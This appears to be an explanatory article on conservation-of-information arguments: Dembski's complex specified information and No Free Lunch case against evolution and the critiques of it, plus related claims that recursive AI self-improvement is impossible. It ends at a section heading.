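# Conservation-of-information arguments against evolution and against self-improving AI

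## What information, search and self-improvement mean in these arguments

Conservation-of-information arguments start from the idea that a process can pass information along but cannot make more of it. Their proponents have applied that idea to biological evolution and, separately, to AI systems that improve themselves. In plain words, the two claims are:

- Evolution cannot create information. Whatever information living things contain was already present in some source, and mutation and natural selection have only moved it around.
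- A self-improving program cannot create information either. Whatever its successors can do was already implicit in the original program, so it will stall unless information reaches it from outside.

The claim about evolution comes mainly from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University. In *The Conservation of Information* Dembski compared information to money and wrote that it "can only originate from a prior information source". He calls the principle self-evident in *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity* (2026), and in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* he likens it to the second law of thermodynamics, because both state what nature cannot do. The biologist Peter Medawar had already written of a "Law of Conservation of Information" in the 1980s, as Dembski recounts in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), an article for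 the site Evolution News & Views. Medawar was referring to mathematical and computational systems, which only draw out what their axioms already imply. His version is arguably closer to the AI claim than to anything in biology.

Dembski's version belongs to intelligent design, which PBS's *Intelligent Design on Trial* summarises as the view that some features of life and the universe are too complex to have natural causes and are better explained by an intelligent designer. Almost all biologists reject intelligent design. In 2005, a US federal judge ruled in Kitzmiller v. Dover that it is not science and barred a Pennsylvania school district from bringing it into biology lessons.

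Dembski thinks natural selection is insufficient. It needs variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (in a particular environment, some variants leave more offspring than others). When all three are present, the variants that reproduce best become common over generations. Dembski describes a simple laboratory case, modelled on experiments that the cell biologist Kenneth Miller likes to cite. An experimenter changes one DNA base in a bacterium, so that an enzyme it needs to digest a certain food almost stops working. The bacteria start on other food, which the experimenter slowly replaces with the food that requires the enzyme. Copying errors keep producing slightly different bacteria. Most of the differences don't help, but a mutant with a working enzyme can eat and divide, and its descendants inherit the repaired gene while the rest of the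 population starves.

Something similar has happened with no experimenter selecting for it. Nylon has existed only since 1935, and some bacteria have since evolved an enzyme that digests it. Dembski grants in Evolution News & Views that these bacteria gained new information, and adds that they gained it "from their environments". So the dispute is mainly about where genomes get new information and whether that source needs an intelligent origin.

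The AI claim has no single author. A Twitter user, @atroyn, argued in a thread that Kolmogorov complexity (a measure of information defined below) makes recursive self-improvement impossible, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement*, quotes the thread and rebuts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes and rejects much the same reasoning in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a related but more careful argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that a model trained only to imitate its own output has no direction in which to improve, but say that this falls short of a universal impossibility theorem. Dembski is also sceptical about AI, and calls human-like machine intelligence a myth in a conversation reported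 in Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025).

### Three measures of information

Mathematicians measure information in several ways, and an object that scores high on one measure can score close to zero on another. Both claims use the word "information" as though there were only one measure.

**Surprisal** is the information in a single event, and it depends only on how probable the event was:

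I(E) = −log₂ P(E)

Three heads in a row with a fair coin have probability 1/8, which is 3 bits, and twenty heads are 20 bits. The logarithm is convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Dembski's other example is poker. There are 2,598,960 possible hands and 4 of them are royal flushes, so learning that someone holds a royal flush gives 19.3 bits, while learning that someone holds a single pair (42% of hands) gives 1.2. But learning the exact five cards gives 21.3 bits for any hand. Surprisal is therefore a property of an event *under a probability distribution*. Describing the event differently or assuming a different distribution changes the number, even if the cards are the same.

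The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the average surprisal over all its outcomes. It measures how uncertain one is about X before observing it.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. An example from Zenil and colleagues is easy to follow with small numbers. A prize is in one of eight equally likely boxes, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A player opens four boxes. Half the time the player finds the prize and gains all 3 bits. Otherwise four closed boxes remain, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the player gains 1 bit. The average gain, 2 bits, is the mutual information between the prize's location and what the player saw.

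Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. Suppose the player writes down what she saw and gives the note to a friend who knows nothing else about the boxes. However well the friend reasons, his conclusions cannot contain more than those 2 bits about the prize. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

**Kolmogorov complexity** needs no probabilities at all. It is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U output the object x:

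K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million ones has a very short program, "print 1 a million times". Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, and the print-and-repeat instruction adds a small fixed amount that depends on the choice of computer. A string of a million coin flips almost never has a program much shorter than itself. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. No general procedure can compute K, the length of a string's shortest program, exactly. Finding a short program only gives an upper bound on K.

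Kolmogorov complexity is very different from what people ordinarily mean by "complexity". Yudkowsky points out that a whole universe that unfolds from simple laws could have a Kolmogorov complexity of a few hundred bits, while a single planet inside it would have far more, because a program that outputs just the planet must also specify where to find it. The program's running time does not affect the measure.

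The table applies the three measures to the same objects. The gene is hypothetical and has 1,000 DNA bases, each of which can be any of four letters (2 bits).

| Object | Surprisal | Mutual information | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million random bits | 1,000,000 bits, for fair coin flips | 0 with next week's weather; 1,000,000 bits with a perfect copy | Almost certainly close to 1,000,000 bits |
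| The first million binary digits of pi | 1,000,000 bits if coin flips produced them; 0 if a program for pi did | 0 with everything, since the digits could not have been different | Perhaps a thousand bits, for a short program |
| A working gene | 2,000 bits if all sequences were equally likely; near 0 if the organism copied it from a parent | Above 0 with an environment that selected for it; the amount depends on a model of both | At most about 2,000 bits; nobody can know the exact value |

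Mutual information is an average, so the middle entry for the gene strictly makes sense only if we treat the gene as one draw from many possible genes in many possible environments. None of the columns measures what the gene does. A random string of 1,000 bases that codes for nothing would also have 2,000 bits of surprisal under the uniform distribution, and its Kolmogorov complexity would probably be at least as high.

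Whether information can increase depends on which measure is meant. The player's mutual information about the prize cannot increase while she only thinks about what she has already seen, but it rises from 2 bits to 2.4 if she opens a fifth box. The Kolmogorov complexity of a program that runs with no input and no source of true randomness cannot increase, apart from a small correction. If the program flips a coin a million times and stores the results, its complexity rises by about a million bits, though it has gained nothing useful. Surprisal increases easily, since each further coin toss adds a bit to the surprisal of the whole sequence. A claim that "the information in a genome" cannot increase is neither true nor false if it means surprisal but specifies no distribution, because surprisal has no value without one.

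Unqualified claims on either side can therefore mislead. In *Index to Creationist Claims*, a catalogue of rebuttals, Isaak (2003) seems to go too far in answering Dembski that no recognised theory of information has a conservation law. Zenil and colleagues use the phrase "information conservation" for the data-processing inequality and for related results by Leonid Levin about Kolmogorov-style information. These are theorems that hold under stated conditions, and much of the dispute is about whether organisms and AI systems meet those conditions. Dembski also has his own measure, complex specified information, for outcomes that are very improbable and also match an independently given pattern.

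### Search, targets and fitness

Dembski's later arguments concern search. A **search space** is the set of all candidates, and the **target** is the subset that counts as success. **Blind search** draws candidates at random, without guidance. If all candidates are equally likely, its chance of success on one draw is the target's share of the space.

The standard toy example comes from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The target is the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and the search space is every string of 28 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. There are 27²⁸ such strings, or roughly 10⁴⁰, so a single blind guess has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of success, and a correct guess has a surprisal of about 133 bits.

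A **fitness function** is a rule that gives every candidate a score. In Dawkins's program, the score is the number of characters that match the target phrase. The program makes copies of a string with random errors, keeps the copy with the highest score, and repeats. A string with five correct letters beats one with four, so progress comes one letter at a time and the program is almost certain to reach the phrase. If the rule instead gave 1 to the complete phrase and 0 to everything else, the same copying and selecting would do no better than blind guessing until it happened to produce the phrase. In biology, the fitness function is the environment's effect on reproduction. Changing the food supply, as in the enzyme experiment, changes the scores, although nobody has written down a score or a target.

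Dembski's example of a biological search space is the set of all chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are about 10¹³⁰ such chains. His target is the set of chains that fold and so might work as proteins. He puts their share at no more than 1 in 10⁶⁰, citing laboratory work that began with the biochemist Robert Sauer. If that were right, one blind draw that hit the target would have a surprisal of at least 199 bits. This figure assumes that every chain is equally likely, as in a blind search, but organisms don't acquire their proteins that way.

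Dembski tries to define "search" so that it doesn't require a searcher who wants something, because calling evolution a search might otherwise sound like a trick. In his sense, a search is anything that gives a probability distribution over the search space, and it does better the more probability falls on the target. The definition is usable but very broad, since rain running downhill would qualify as a search with the sea as its target.

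### Self-improvement and closed systems

The idea of a machine that designs better machines goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes both Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who compared self-improvement to evolution well before anyone used the comparison as an objection. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could really improve themselves.

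**Recursive self-improvement** means that a system makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that Anthropic has not reached that point yet. People also use "self-improvement" for much less, such as a model that critiques its own answers or writes practice examples for a later model. Zenil and colleagues distinguish these uses from Good's scheme, in which each gain in ability must also improve the process that produces the next gain.

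A **closed system** receives no input after it starts. **Outside feedback** is any signal that a system did not generate itself, such as the result of a test, game, proof check or experiment. In a 2008 mailing-list post titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement with everything external removed. He ruled out genetic algorithms (programs that mutate and select candidates) because their agents do not choose the fitness function. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information about how to improve, since his agents had to "figure it out for themselves".

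The boundary of such a system is not always obvious. A Go program that learns by playing against itself generates all its own games, and if the rules of Go are part of its code, the whole program is a closed system by the definition above. Zenil and colleagues nonetheless say that its learning is not closed in the sense that matters to them, because the rules determine who won, regardless of the program's current style of play. Both descriptions are correct, because the first applies to all the code and the second to the part that learns, which gets feedback from outside itself. We therefore can't automatically infer how well the learning part plays Go from a theorem about the whole program's Kolmogorov complexity.

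A system can run without humans and still not be "closed". A laboratory robot that reads instruments and runs experiments with nobody in the building is an open system, because sensor readings and failed experiments are outside signals, just as human writing is. However, Zenil and colleagues note that even a large body of real data may correct very little if the model already represents what is in it.

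## Complex specified information and the claim that nature cannot produce it

Dembski's first conservation law, which he developed between 1997 and 2002, is about complex specified information (CSI). Improbability alone is no evidence of design, since any random sequence of 250 DNA bases has a surprisal of 500 bits if all sequences are equally likely. Whether a sequence has CSI therefore also depends on what counts as a pattern.

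### Archers, patterns and the 500-bit threshold

Dembski (1997), in *Intelligent Design as a Theory of Information*, illustrates specification with an archer facing a wall too large to miss. The archer might paint a target and then hit the bull's-eye, or shoot first and paint the target around the arrow. The arrow lands in the same improbable spot in both cases, but only the first shot is evidence of skill. Dembski calls a pattern given independently of the outcome a *specification*, and a pattern read off the outcome afterwards a *fabrication*. An outcome has complex specified information (CSI) if it matches a specification that a random outcome would almost never match.

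Dembski put "almost never" at a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits. He multiplied 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe by 10⁴⁵ changes of state per second and 10²⁵ seconds to get 10¹⁵⁰, an upper limit on how many events could ever have taken place. Felsenstein (2007), in *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?*, accepts that mutation alone would be very unlikely to produce a pattern that improbable even once. For genomes, he takes the relevant pattern to be fitness, so the specified information in a gene depends on what fraction of all possible sequences would do at least as well.

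Dembski's best-known example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who was supposed to decide fairly which party came first on the ballot. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. The pattern is "at least 40 Democrats", which a fair coin would produce with probability 42/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 50 billion. Dembski rejects chance as the explanation and infers design. This improbability amounts to only 36 bits, but the reasoning is the same as for 500 bits.

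### The law and the pre-image proof

In *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski wrote that "the complex specified information in an isolated system of natural causes does not increase". He argues that chance can't produce complex specified information (CSI) because the threshold is too high. He models a natural law as a function f, which turns a present state x into a later state f(x), and argues that functions add no information. He treats a process that combines chance and law, such as mutation followed by selection, as random draws fed into a function, and concludes that it can't produce CSI either.

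In his 1997 article, Dembski argues that if a computer program A fully determines its output B, then B has no surprisal once we know A, so the surprisal of A and B together equals that of A alone. Similarly, two copies of *Hamlet* contain no more information than one. This is correct, but it has no bearing on whether B matches a pattern that A does not.

Dembski later presented this equation as an instance of Medawar's "Law of Conservation of Information". Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, reply that the two are not comparable. Medawar was writing about axioms in a popular book. He didn't mention probabilities, and he challenged readers to find an exception instead of giving a proof. His law can be made rigorous for Kolmogorov complexity, but CSI is nearly the reverse of Kolmogorov complexity. Five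 hundred heads in a row can be produced by a very short program, yet they have a great deal of CSI if the coin is fair. A limit on how far Kolmogorov complexity can rise therefore doesn't prevent a program from overwriting a random string with ones, which lowers the string's Kolmogorov complexity and gives it a striking pattern.

The actual proof in *No Free Lunch* uses pre-images. Let T be the target, meaning all later states that match the pattern. The pre-image of T, written f⁻¹(T), is the set of all starting states that f carries into T. Then f(x) is in T exactly when x is in the pre-image, so

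P(f(x) ∈ T) = P(x ∈ f⁻¹(T))

If the final state fell in T and so carried 500 bits of information, then the starting state fell in f⁻¹(T) and also carried 500 bits. Dembski concludes that the starting state already contained the CSI and that f only passed it on.

The equation is true for every function, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Felsenstein shows why with a photograph of a zinnia, reduced to 101 by 100 pixels, of which 3,511 are black and the rest white. There are about 10³⁰⁴⁰ possible images of that size. He supposes that at most 10¹⁰⁰ of them look as much like a flower as this one, which gives the photograph more than 9,700 bits of specified information for the pattern "like a flower". He then shuffles the pixels with a reproducible pseudorandom permutation, and the result looks like static. Anyone with the permutation can reverse it, so no information is lost in the ordinary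 sense, but the image no longer matches the pattern. Reversing the permutation is a deterministic function, and it turns an image that doesn't match the pattern into one that matches it extremely well.

Dembski's proof holds in this case only because it changes the pattern from "like a flower" to "like a flower once unscrambled". The static matches the new pattern, and exactly as many images match it as match the old one. But the question in biology is how DNA came to code for a highly fit organism, and a scrambled genome doesn't code for one, even if somebody could in principle unscramble it. To apply to that question, the proof would have to use the same pattern before and after the change.

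Felsenstein could unscramble the picture only because he had scrambled it, and a permutation picked at random would have produced more static. The flower therefore doesn't show that natural selection can build adaptations, only that no theorem covering all functions can rule it out. To show that selection can build them, Felsenstein has a separate calculation based on the spread of a fitter variant through a population.

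Elsberry and Shallit raise a different objection, which is that an observer who doesn't know f can't identify the pre-image as a specification. Dembski's rules require it to be one, meaning a pattern that an observer could identify from background knowledge. Suppose a black box decrypts gibberish into a 1,000-character English message. An observer who doesn't know the cipher recognises the English as specified but can't specify the gibberish, so from her point of view the box has created CSI. Dembski himself wrote in 1997 that an intercepted coded message is unspecified until someone breaks the code. The proof could be limited to functions that the observer already knows, but for a living organism f would include billions of years of causes.

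Just after the proof, Dembski acknowledged part of the problem. He said he had neglected "the possibility that functions might add information" and proposed counting x and f together, but he gave no way to measure the information in f. Elsberry and Shallit try the obvious measure on Dawkins's weasel program, treating its fitness function as a random pick from all functions that give each 28-character string a score from 0 to 28. By this measure the function contains about 5.8 × 10⁴⁰ bits, although a few dozen characters of code can express it. If natural laws may contain that much information, the law of conservation places no useful limit on what they can produce.

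### Which probability distribution?

Elsberry and Shallit also object that Dembski calculates probabilities in two incompatible ways. Sometimes he assumes that all outcomes are equally likely, and sometimes he uses the probability that the actual process would produce the outcome. In one passage of *No Free Lunch*, he gives the weasel phrase zero complexity because Dawkins's program is certain to reach it. A few pages later, he gives the same phrase the tiny probability of guessing it at random and counts it as an instance of specified complexity.

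In another of their examples, the amount of CSI depends on which probabilities are assumed. A process starts with an empty string and at each step adds the same random digit, 0 or 1, to both ends. After n steps the string is a palindrome with 2n digits. Only one in 2ⁿ strings of that length is a palindrome, so if all strings are equally likely, the result has n bits of CSI. Coin flips and copying therefore reach Dembski's threshold in 500 steps. If the probabilities come from the actual process instead, a palindrome is certain, so the CSI is zero.

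The choice of probabilities is a serious problem for the law, arguably worse than the errors in the proof. If we assume all outcomes are equally likely, the law is false, because the palindrome procedure violates it. If the probabilities come from the actual process, the pre-image equation holds and so does the law. But then nobody can say that a gene has 500 bits of CSI without first showing that evolution was very unlikely to produce it, which is what the law was supposed to establish.

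The same example can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the probabilities assumed. In the film *Contact*, astronomers receive a signal that lists prime numbers, and Dembski uses a version with 1,000 binary digits that represents the primes up to 89. He gives its probability as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. Elsberry and Shallit point out that about 98% of the digits are 1s. A random source with that bias would produce this string with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, far above Dembski's limit. They also noticed that the string printed in his book leaves out the prime 59, so it doesn't match its description.

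They also complain that Dembski uses the term inconsistently. In some places he treats CSI as an amount, and in others as something an object either has or lacks. He has even attributed CSI to the 16-digit number on a Visa card, which could have at most 53 bits.

### Eliminating natural causes first

Dembski's procedure for detecting design asks whether a known natural law explains the outcome, then whether chance does, and attributes whatever remains to design. Devine (2018), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, objects to the order of these steps because the first can consider only known laws and mechanisms. An outcome with an unknown cause is then tested only against pure chance, which is a poor explanation for nearly every orderly thing in nature.

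Dembski attributes ordinary six-sided snow crystals to natural law because they follow from the properties of water. But some rare crystals are triangular, and when Elsberry and Shallit wrote, nobody had a detailed physical explanation for them, so Dembski's procedure would classify them as designed. Elsberry and Shallit contrast this with how astronomers responded in 1967, when Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses arriving every 1.337 seconds. Her team considered an intelligent source and named the first signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They gave up the idea partly because similar signals turned up from other directions, and several separate civilisations seemed implausible. They had compared design with other explanations instead of accepting it by default, and the pulses turned out to come from spinning neutron stars.

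Devine would test for chance first, using a string's "deficiency in randomness", which is its length minus its Kolmogorov complexity. A program of little more than 8 bits can produce 200 heads in a row, so their deficiency is about 192. Few strings can be compressed that much, so a fair coin is very unlikely to have produced one with a high deficiency. After ruling out chance, he would compare natural law with design. He also objects that Dembski's formula gives 200 heads the same score as a mixture of 180 heads and 20 tails. This objection seems hasty, because in the Caputo case Dembski counted every sequence at least as extreme as the one observed. By that method, the mixture would score about 109 bits and the 200 heads would score 200.

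Devine also argues that Dembski's "fourth law" of thermodynamics adds nothing to the second. If we replace Dembski's measure with deficiency in randomness, CSI is high when entropy is low. The second law prevents the entropy of a closed system from falling, so CSI in a closed system can't rise. Under this reading, the fourth law doesn't apply to the Earth, which receives low-entropy light from the sun and gives off heat. The reading is generous to Dembski, since it gives him a better measure than his own. It removes the supposed ban on new order, but it doesn't explain how sunlight leads to wings or enzymes.

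### Dembski's replies

Dembski has often answered his critics. Wein's *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates* (2002) links to two of these responses, "Obsessively Criticized but Scarcely Refuted" and "The Fantasy Life of Richard Wein".

One reply is that CSI is "holistic", so small gains don't add up to 500 bits. This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 article, in which Dembski chose logarithms so that the information in independent events would add. Asked about the natural nuclear reactors at Oklo in Gabon, he answered that if they turned out to meet his criterion, they might be designed. Elsberry and Shallit say this answer makes the claim that nature cannot produce CSI unfalsifiable.

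Dembski also accepts that bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance by Darwinian means, which Felsenstein thinks undercuts the whole argument. The pre-image proof doesn't depend on the 500-bit threshold. If the proof worked, natural laws couldn't produce a gain of 10 bits any more than a gain of 500. So Dembski couldn't defend it by answering that resistance often takes only a mutation or two, well below 500 bits.

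A later defence, Mind Matters' *Does information theory support design in nature?* (2018), cites the data-processing inequality and Levin's related law, and concludes that randomness and determinism can't create CSI. Both theorems are true, but they concern mutual information and cover only processes that get no further access to the thing the information is about. They don't cover an evolving population, because the environment acts on it in every generation.

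The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), which Dembski wrote with the computer scientist Winston Ewert, defines specified complexity as surprisal minus the length of the shortest description:

SC(E) = I(E) − K(E)

For fair coin flips, this is the deficiency in randomness that Devine had recommended. It is an improvement because a contrived pattern now takes many bits to describe and so scores low. But I(E) still depends on an assumed distribution. Two hundred heads score about 190 bits if we assume a fair coin, and less than zero if we assume a two-headed one.

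By then the conservation law had changed as well. Dembski wrote in Evolution News & Views in 2012 that conservation of information, as he and Marks use the term, "applies to search". The Intelligent Design the Future podcast episode *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026) presents specified complexity and the conservation law as two separate pillars of intelligent design.

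## The No Free Lunch theorems and their use against evolution

Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch* takes its title from theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems compare search methods, such as the programs engineers use to look for a good design among billions of candidates. Dembski argued that they rule out natural selection as a source of complex organisms. The theorems are correct, so the dispute is over whether their conditions hold for organisms.

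### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite search space X and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every point in X a score from Y, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. An algorithm is a rule that takes the points sampled so far, together with their scores, and picks a point that it has not sampled yet. The rule may use random numbers. After m steps, the algorithm has produced an ordered list of m scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any list d, the theorem is

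Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces the list of scores d in m steps on the function f. Each sum counts every possible function once. Dividing both sides by the number of functions turns the sums into averages, so the theorem is about a uniform average over all fitness functions. On that average, every algorithm is equally likely to produce any given list of scores, so all algorithms perform equally on any measure that depends only on the scores. A program that climbs towards higher scores does no better on average than one that picks points at random, or than one that moves towards lower scores while looking for a peak.

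The theorems count only the distinct points a search tries. Many real algorithms return to points they have already tried, but Wolpert and Macready leave out the repeats because anyone can avoid them by keeping a record. Living populations repeat points constantly, since many offspring carry a genotype that already exists. These repeats make evolution more wasteful than the algorithms in the theorem, so they don't exempt it from the result. *The No Free Lunch Theorems, Evolution and Evolutionary Algorithms* points out, however, that natural selection might call for a different measure of success, because the theorem scores a search on every point sampled since it began.

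A toy case shows how the averaging works. Three points, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find a point that scores 1 within two looks.

| Scores of A, B, C | Look at A, then B | Look at C, then B | Non-decreasing from A to C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
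| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |

Both orders succeed on six of the eight functions, though not the same six. Choosing the second look based on the result of the first doesn't help either. If A is 0, four functions remain, and B and C are each 1 in two of them. A search that looked at A twice would succeed on only four of the eight functions, which is why the theorem has to exclude repeated looks.

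Now suppose that only the four non-decreasing functions can occur, each with the same probability. Looking first at C succeeds on three of the four, and looking first at A succeeds on one. With two looks, C then B still succeeds on three, and A then B succeeds on two. The two orders no longer do equally well, because the scores now follow a pattern that suits one order better than the other.

Some restrictions preserve the equality. If exactly one of the three points scores 1, there are three possible functions, and any first look succeeds on one of them. The computer scientist Tom English identified the exact condition, which he summarises in the abstracts posted with English and Greenwood (2008), *Intelligent Design and Evolutionary Computation*. All algorithms have the same distribution of results if and only if functions that are rearrangements of one another are equally probable. Restricting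 the functions to non-decreasing ones violates this condition because it allows 0, 0, 1 but excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0.

### Dembski's argument, premise by premise

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reconstructs Dembski's argument in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007). For a single species in a fixed environment, it goes roughly as follows:

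1. Evolution is a search. The search space is the set of all DNA sequences up to some length, and the target is the set of sequences that would give rise to an organism with specified complexity.
2. Blind search would almost certainly never reach the target.
3. Averaged over all fitness functions, no search does better than blind search.
4. Evolution can therefore reach the target only if its way of searching suits the fitness function, or if the fitness function suits its way of searching.
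5. A match like that is information that must have come from somewhere, and the only known source of it is intelligence.

Häggström fully accepts premise 2. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and he estimates that blind search would need between 10^1000 and 10^1,000,000,000 attempts. Premise 3 is the No Free Lunch theorem. Dembski took the idea of applying it to biology from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had asked where the "good" landscapes (fitness functions on which gradual improvement works) came from.

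Premises 2 and 3 fit together less well than they seem to. The theorem only compares algorithms with each other, and doesn't imply that they all do badly. Suppose there are 100 possible levels of fitness and we draw the fitness function uniformly from all functions. About one genome in 100 would then have the highest fitness, and 459 random attempts would find one with 99% probability. English had already noticed that random search is very efficient under a uniform distribution. PvM (2006), in *Intelligent Design Explained*, reports a related argument by Erik Tellgren, who accepted that the theorem's assumptions lead to rugged landscapes but concluded that evolution's absolute performance on them is "not prohibitively bad".

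Dembski's argument can be repaired by keeping the actual list of fitness values, nearly all of which are zero, and assigning them to genomes at random. Fit genomes are then as rare as Dembski needs them to be, and the theorem still holds, so evolution does no better than blind search. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better on average than any other. Whether the repaired argument applies to real evolution depends on whether real fitness values are arranged like shuffled cards.

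### One mutation as bad as a new genome

Häggström's test uses the standard result that drawing a function uniformly from all possible functions is the same as drawing each point's score independently, with every score equally likely. Similarly, all 36 outcomes of two dice are equally likely exactly when both dice are fair and neither affects the other. The theorem follows from this result. Whatever scores an algorithm has seen so far, every score is still equally likely at any point it hasn't tried, so it makes no difference which of those points it picks next.

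If fitness were assigned to genomes at random, the fitness of a genome would be unrelated to that of its neighbours, the genomes one mutation away. Changing one DNA letter in a healthy person's genome would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence. A human genome has around nine billion possible single-letter substitutions. If one sequence in 10^1000 worked, the expected number of working neighbours would be about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰. Every human mutation would be fatal, and Häggström points out that at the actual mutation rate none of us would be here.

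Real mutations do not behave like this. Häggström notes in a longer preprint, *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), that most single-letter mutations in humans make no detectable difference to fitness. He uses the term "clustering" for the tendency of similar sequences to have similar fitness. Clustering makes step-by-step search worthwhile, because a slightly fitter genome is likely to have other fit genomes near it.

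Averaging uniformly over all fitness functions amounts to near certainty that fitness has no pattern. A defender of Dembski could argue that the average includes the clustered functions along with the disordered ones, so it is the fairest choice for somebody who doesn't know which function is real. Häggström replies with a thought experiment. Suppose biologists measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes, with each pair far away from all the others. The two values in each pair are almost identical, but the values vary a lot from pair to pair. Anybody would conclude that fitness is clustered, except someone who held the uniform assumption, under which the 2,000 measurements give no information about any other genome. No amount of data could change that person's near certainty that fitness has no pattern.

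The remaining possibility, in premise 4, is that the fitness function suits the search. Dembski attributes such a match to a designer, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, which applies only if the uniform assumption holds. Häggström sees no reason to expect nature to follow a uniform distribution over functions. He explains clustering by the tendency of similar causes to have similar effects, which physics and chemistry give us good reason to expect. Richard Wein had made much the same point in 2002, and Dembski dismissed it as "bogus".

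Häggström also concedes that clustering doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach every high peak, since a population might get stuck on a low one. His argument removes the theorem as an objection to evolution but leaves open how far selection can climb on real landscapes. The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse also rejects Dembski's use of the theorems in his 2022 book *The Failures of Mathematical Anti-Evolutionism*.

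### Wolpert's review and the argument about coevolution

Wolpert himself reviewed Dembski's book, and the forum thread *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002) reproduces the text. His main complaint was that the argument "is written in jello", too vague to be right or wrong, because Dembski never specifies the quantities that the theorems require, such as the algorithm and the probabilities of the different problems. Wolpert also criticized biologists for defending evolution with "Popperian incantations" about the scientific method, and he thought there was legitimate room for dispute about the history of life. If Dembski had shown that some biological search outperformed all but a fraction 10⁻⁵⁰ of the alternatives, Wolpert wrote, biology would face "a major mystery".

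That last concession is arguably too generous. Wolpert and Macready proved that, on a fixed problem, the fraction of algorithms that reach a given score within m steps equals the probability that random search reaches it. If Dawkins's weasel program finds its phrase within 10,000 strings, it therefore outperforms all but about one in 10³⁶ algorithms. It does so well because its scores rise one letter at a time and the program uses them. Almost all of the other algorithms are arbitrary rules that nobody would write down.

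Wolpert also objected that species coevolve, so a change in one genome alters the fitness functions that other species face. He wrote that No Free Lunch results do not hold in coevolution. He and Macready later developed this work in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, whose framework also covers biological-style evolution. The evolutionary biologist Allen Orr made the same objection, along with the simpler one that environments change over time.

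Häggström finds both objections unconvincing. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper already contains a theorem for functions that change during the search, which averages over all the ways they could change. He says a version for coevolving species is easy to devise, by averaging over every way a genome's fitness might depend on which other genomes exist. Wolpert disagrees with him about this, but the disagreement matters little for Dembski's argument, because any such average would treat the fitness of neighbouring genomes as unrelated, and the mutation test would rule it out as before.

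According to The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), the intelligent-design writer Eric Holloway took Orr and Wolpert's reliance on coevolution as an admission that the theorem does apply to a simple search with fixed fitness. But the theorem's assumption that all fitness functions are equally likely is just as wrong for a single species in an unchanging environment.

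Dembski replied that coevolution doesn't solve the displacement problem. Displacement is his name for premise 5, the claim that a successful search only moves specified complexity from one place to another. The Japanese wiki page *NFL定理をめぐるDembski* quotes a 2005 blog post in which he complained that Orr had ignored a whole section on displacement in the book. The forum thread with Wolpert's review quotes Dembski saying that his "key point concerns displacement" and that the theorems are only one instance of it. He said he had the idea before he heard of the theorems, and that he was offering an "in-principle mathematical argument", not a strict proof. This makes the theorems much less important to his case, and premise 5 needs support that doesn't depend on them. He later gave premise 5 some mathematics of its own by treating the choice of a search as another search.

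### What counts as a match

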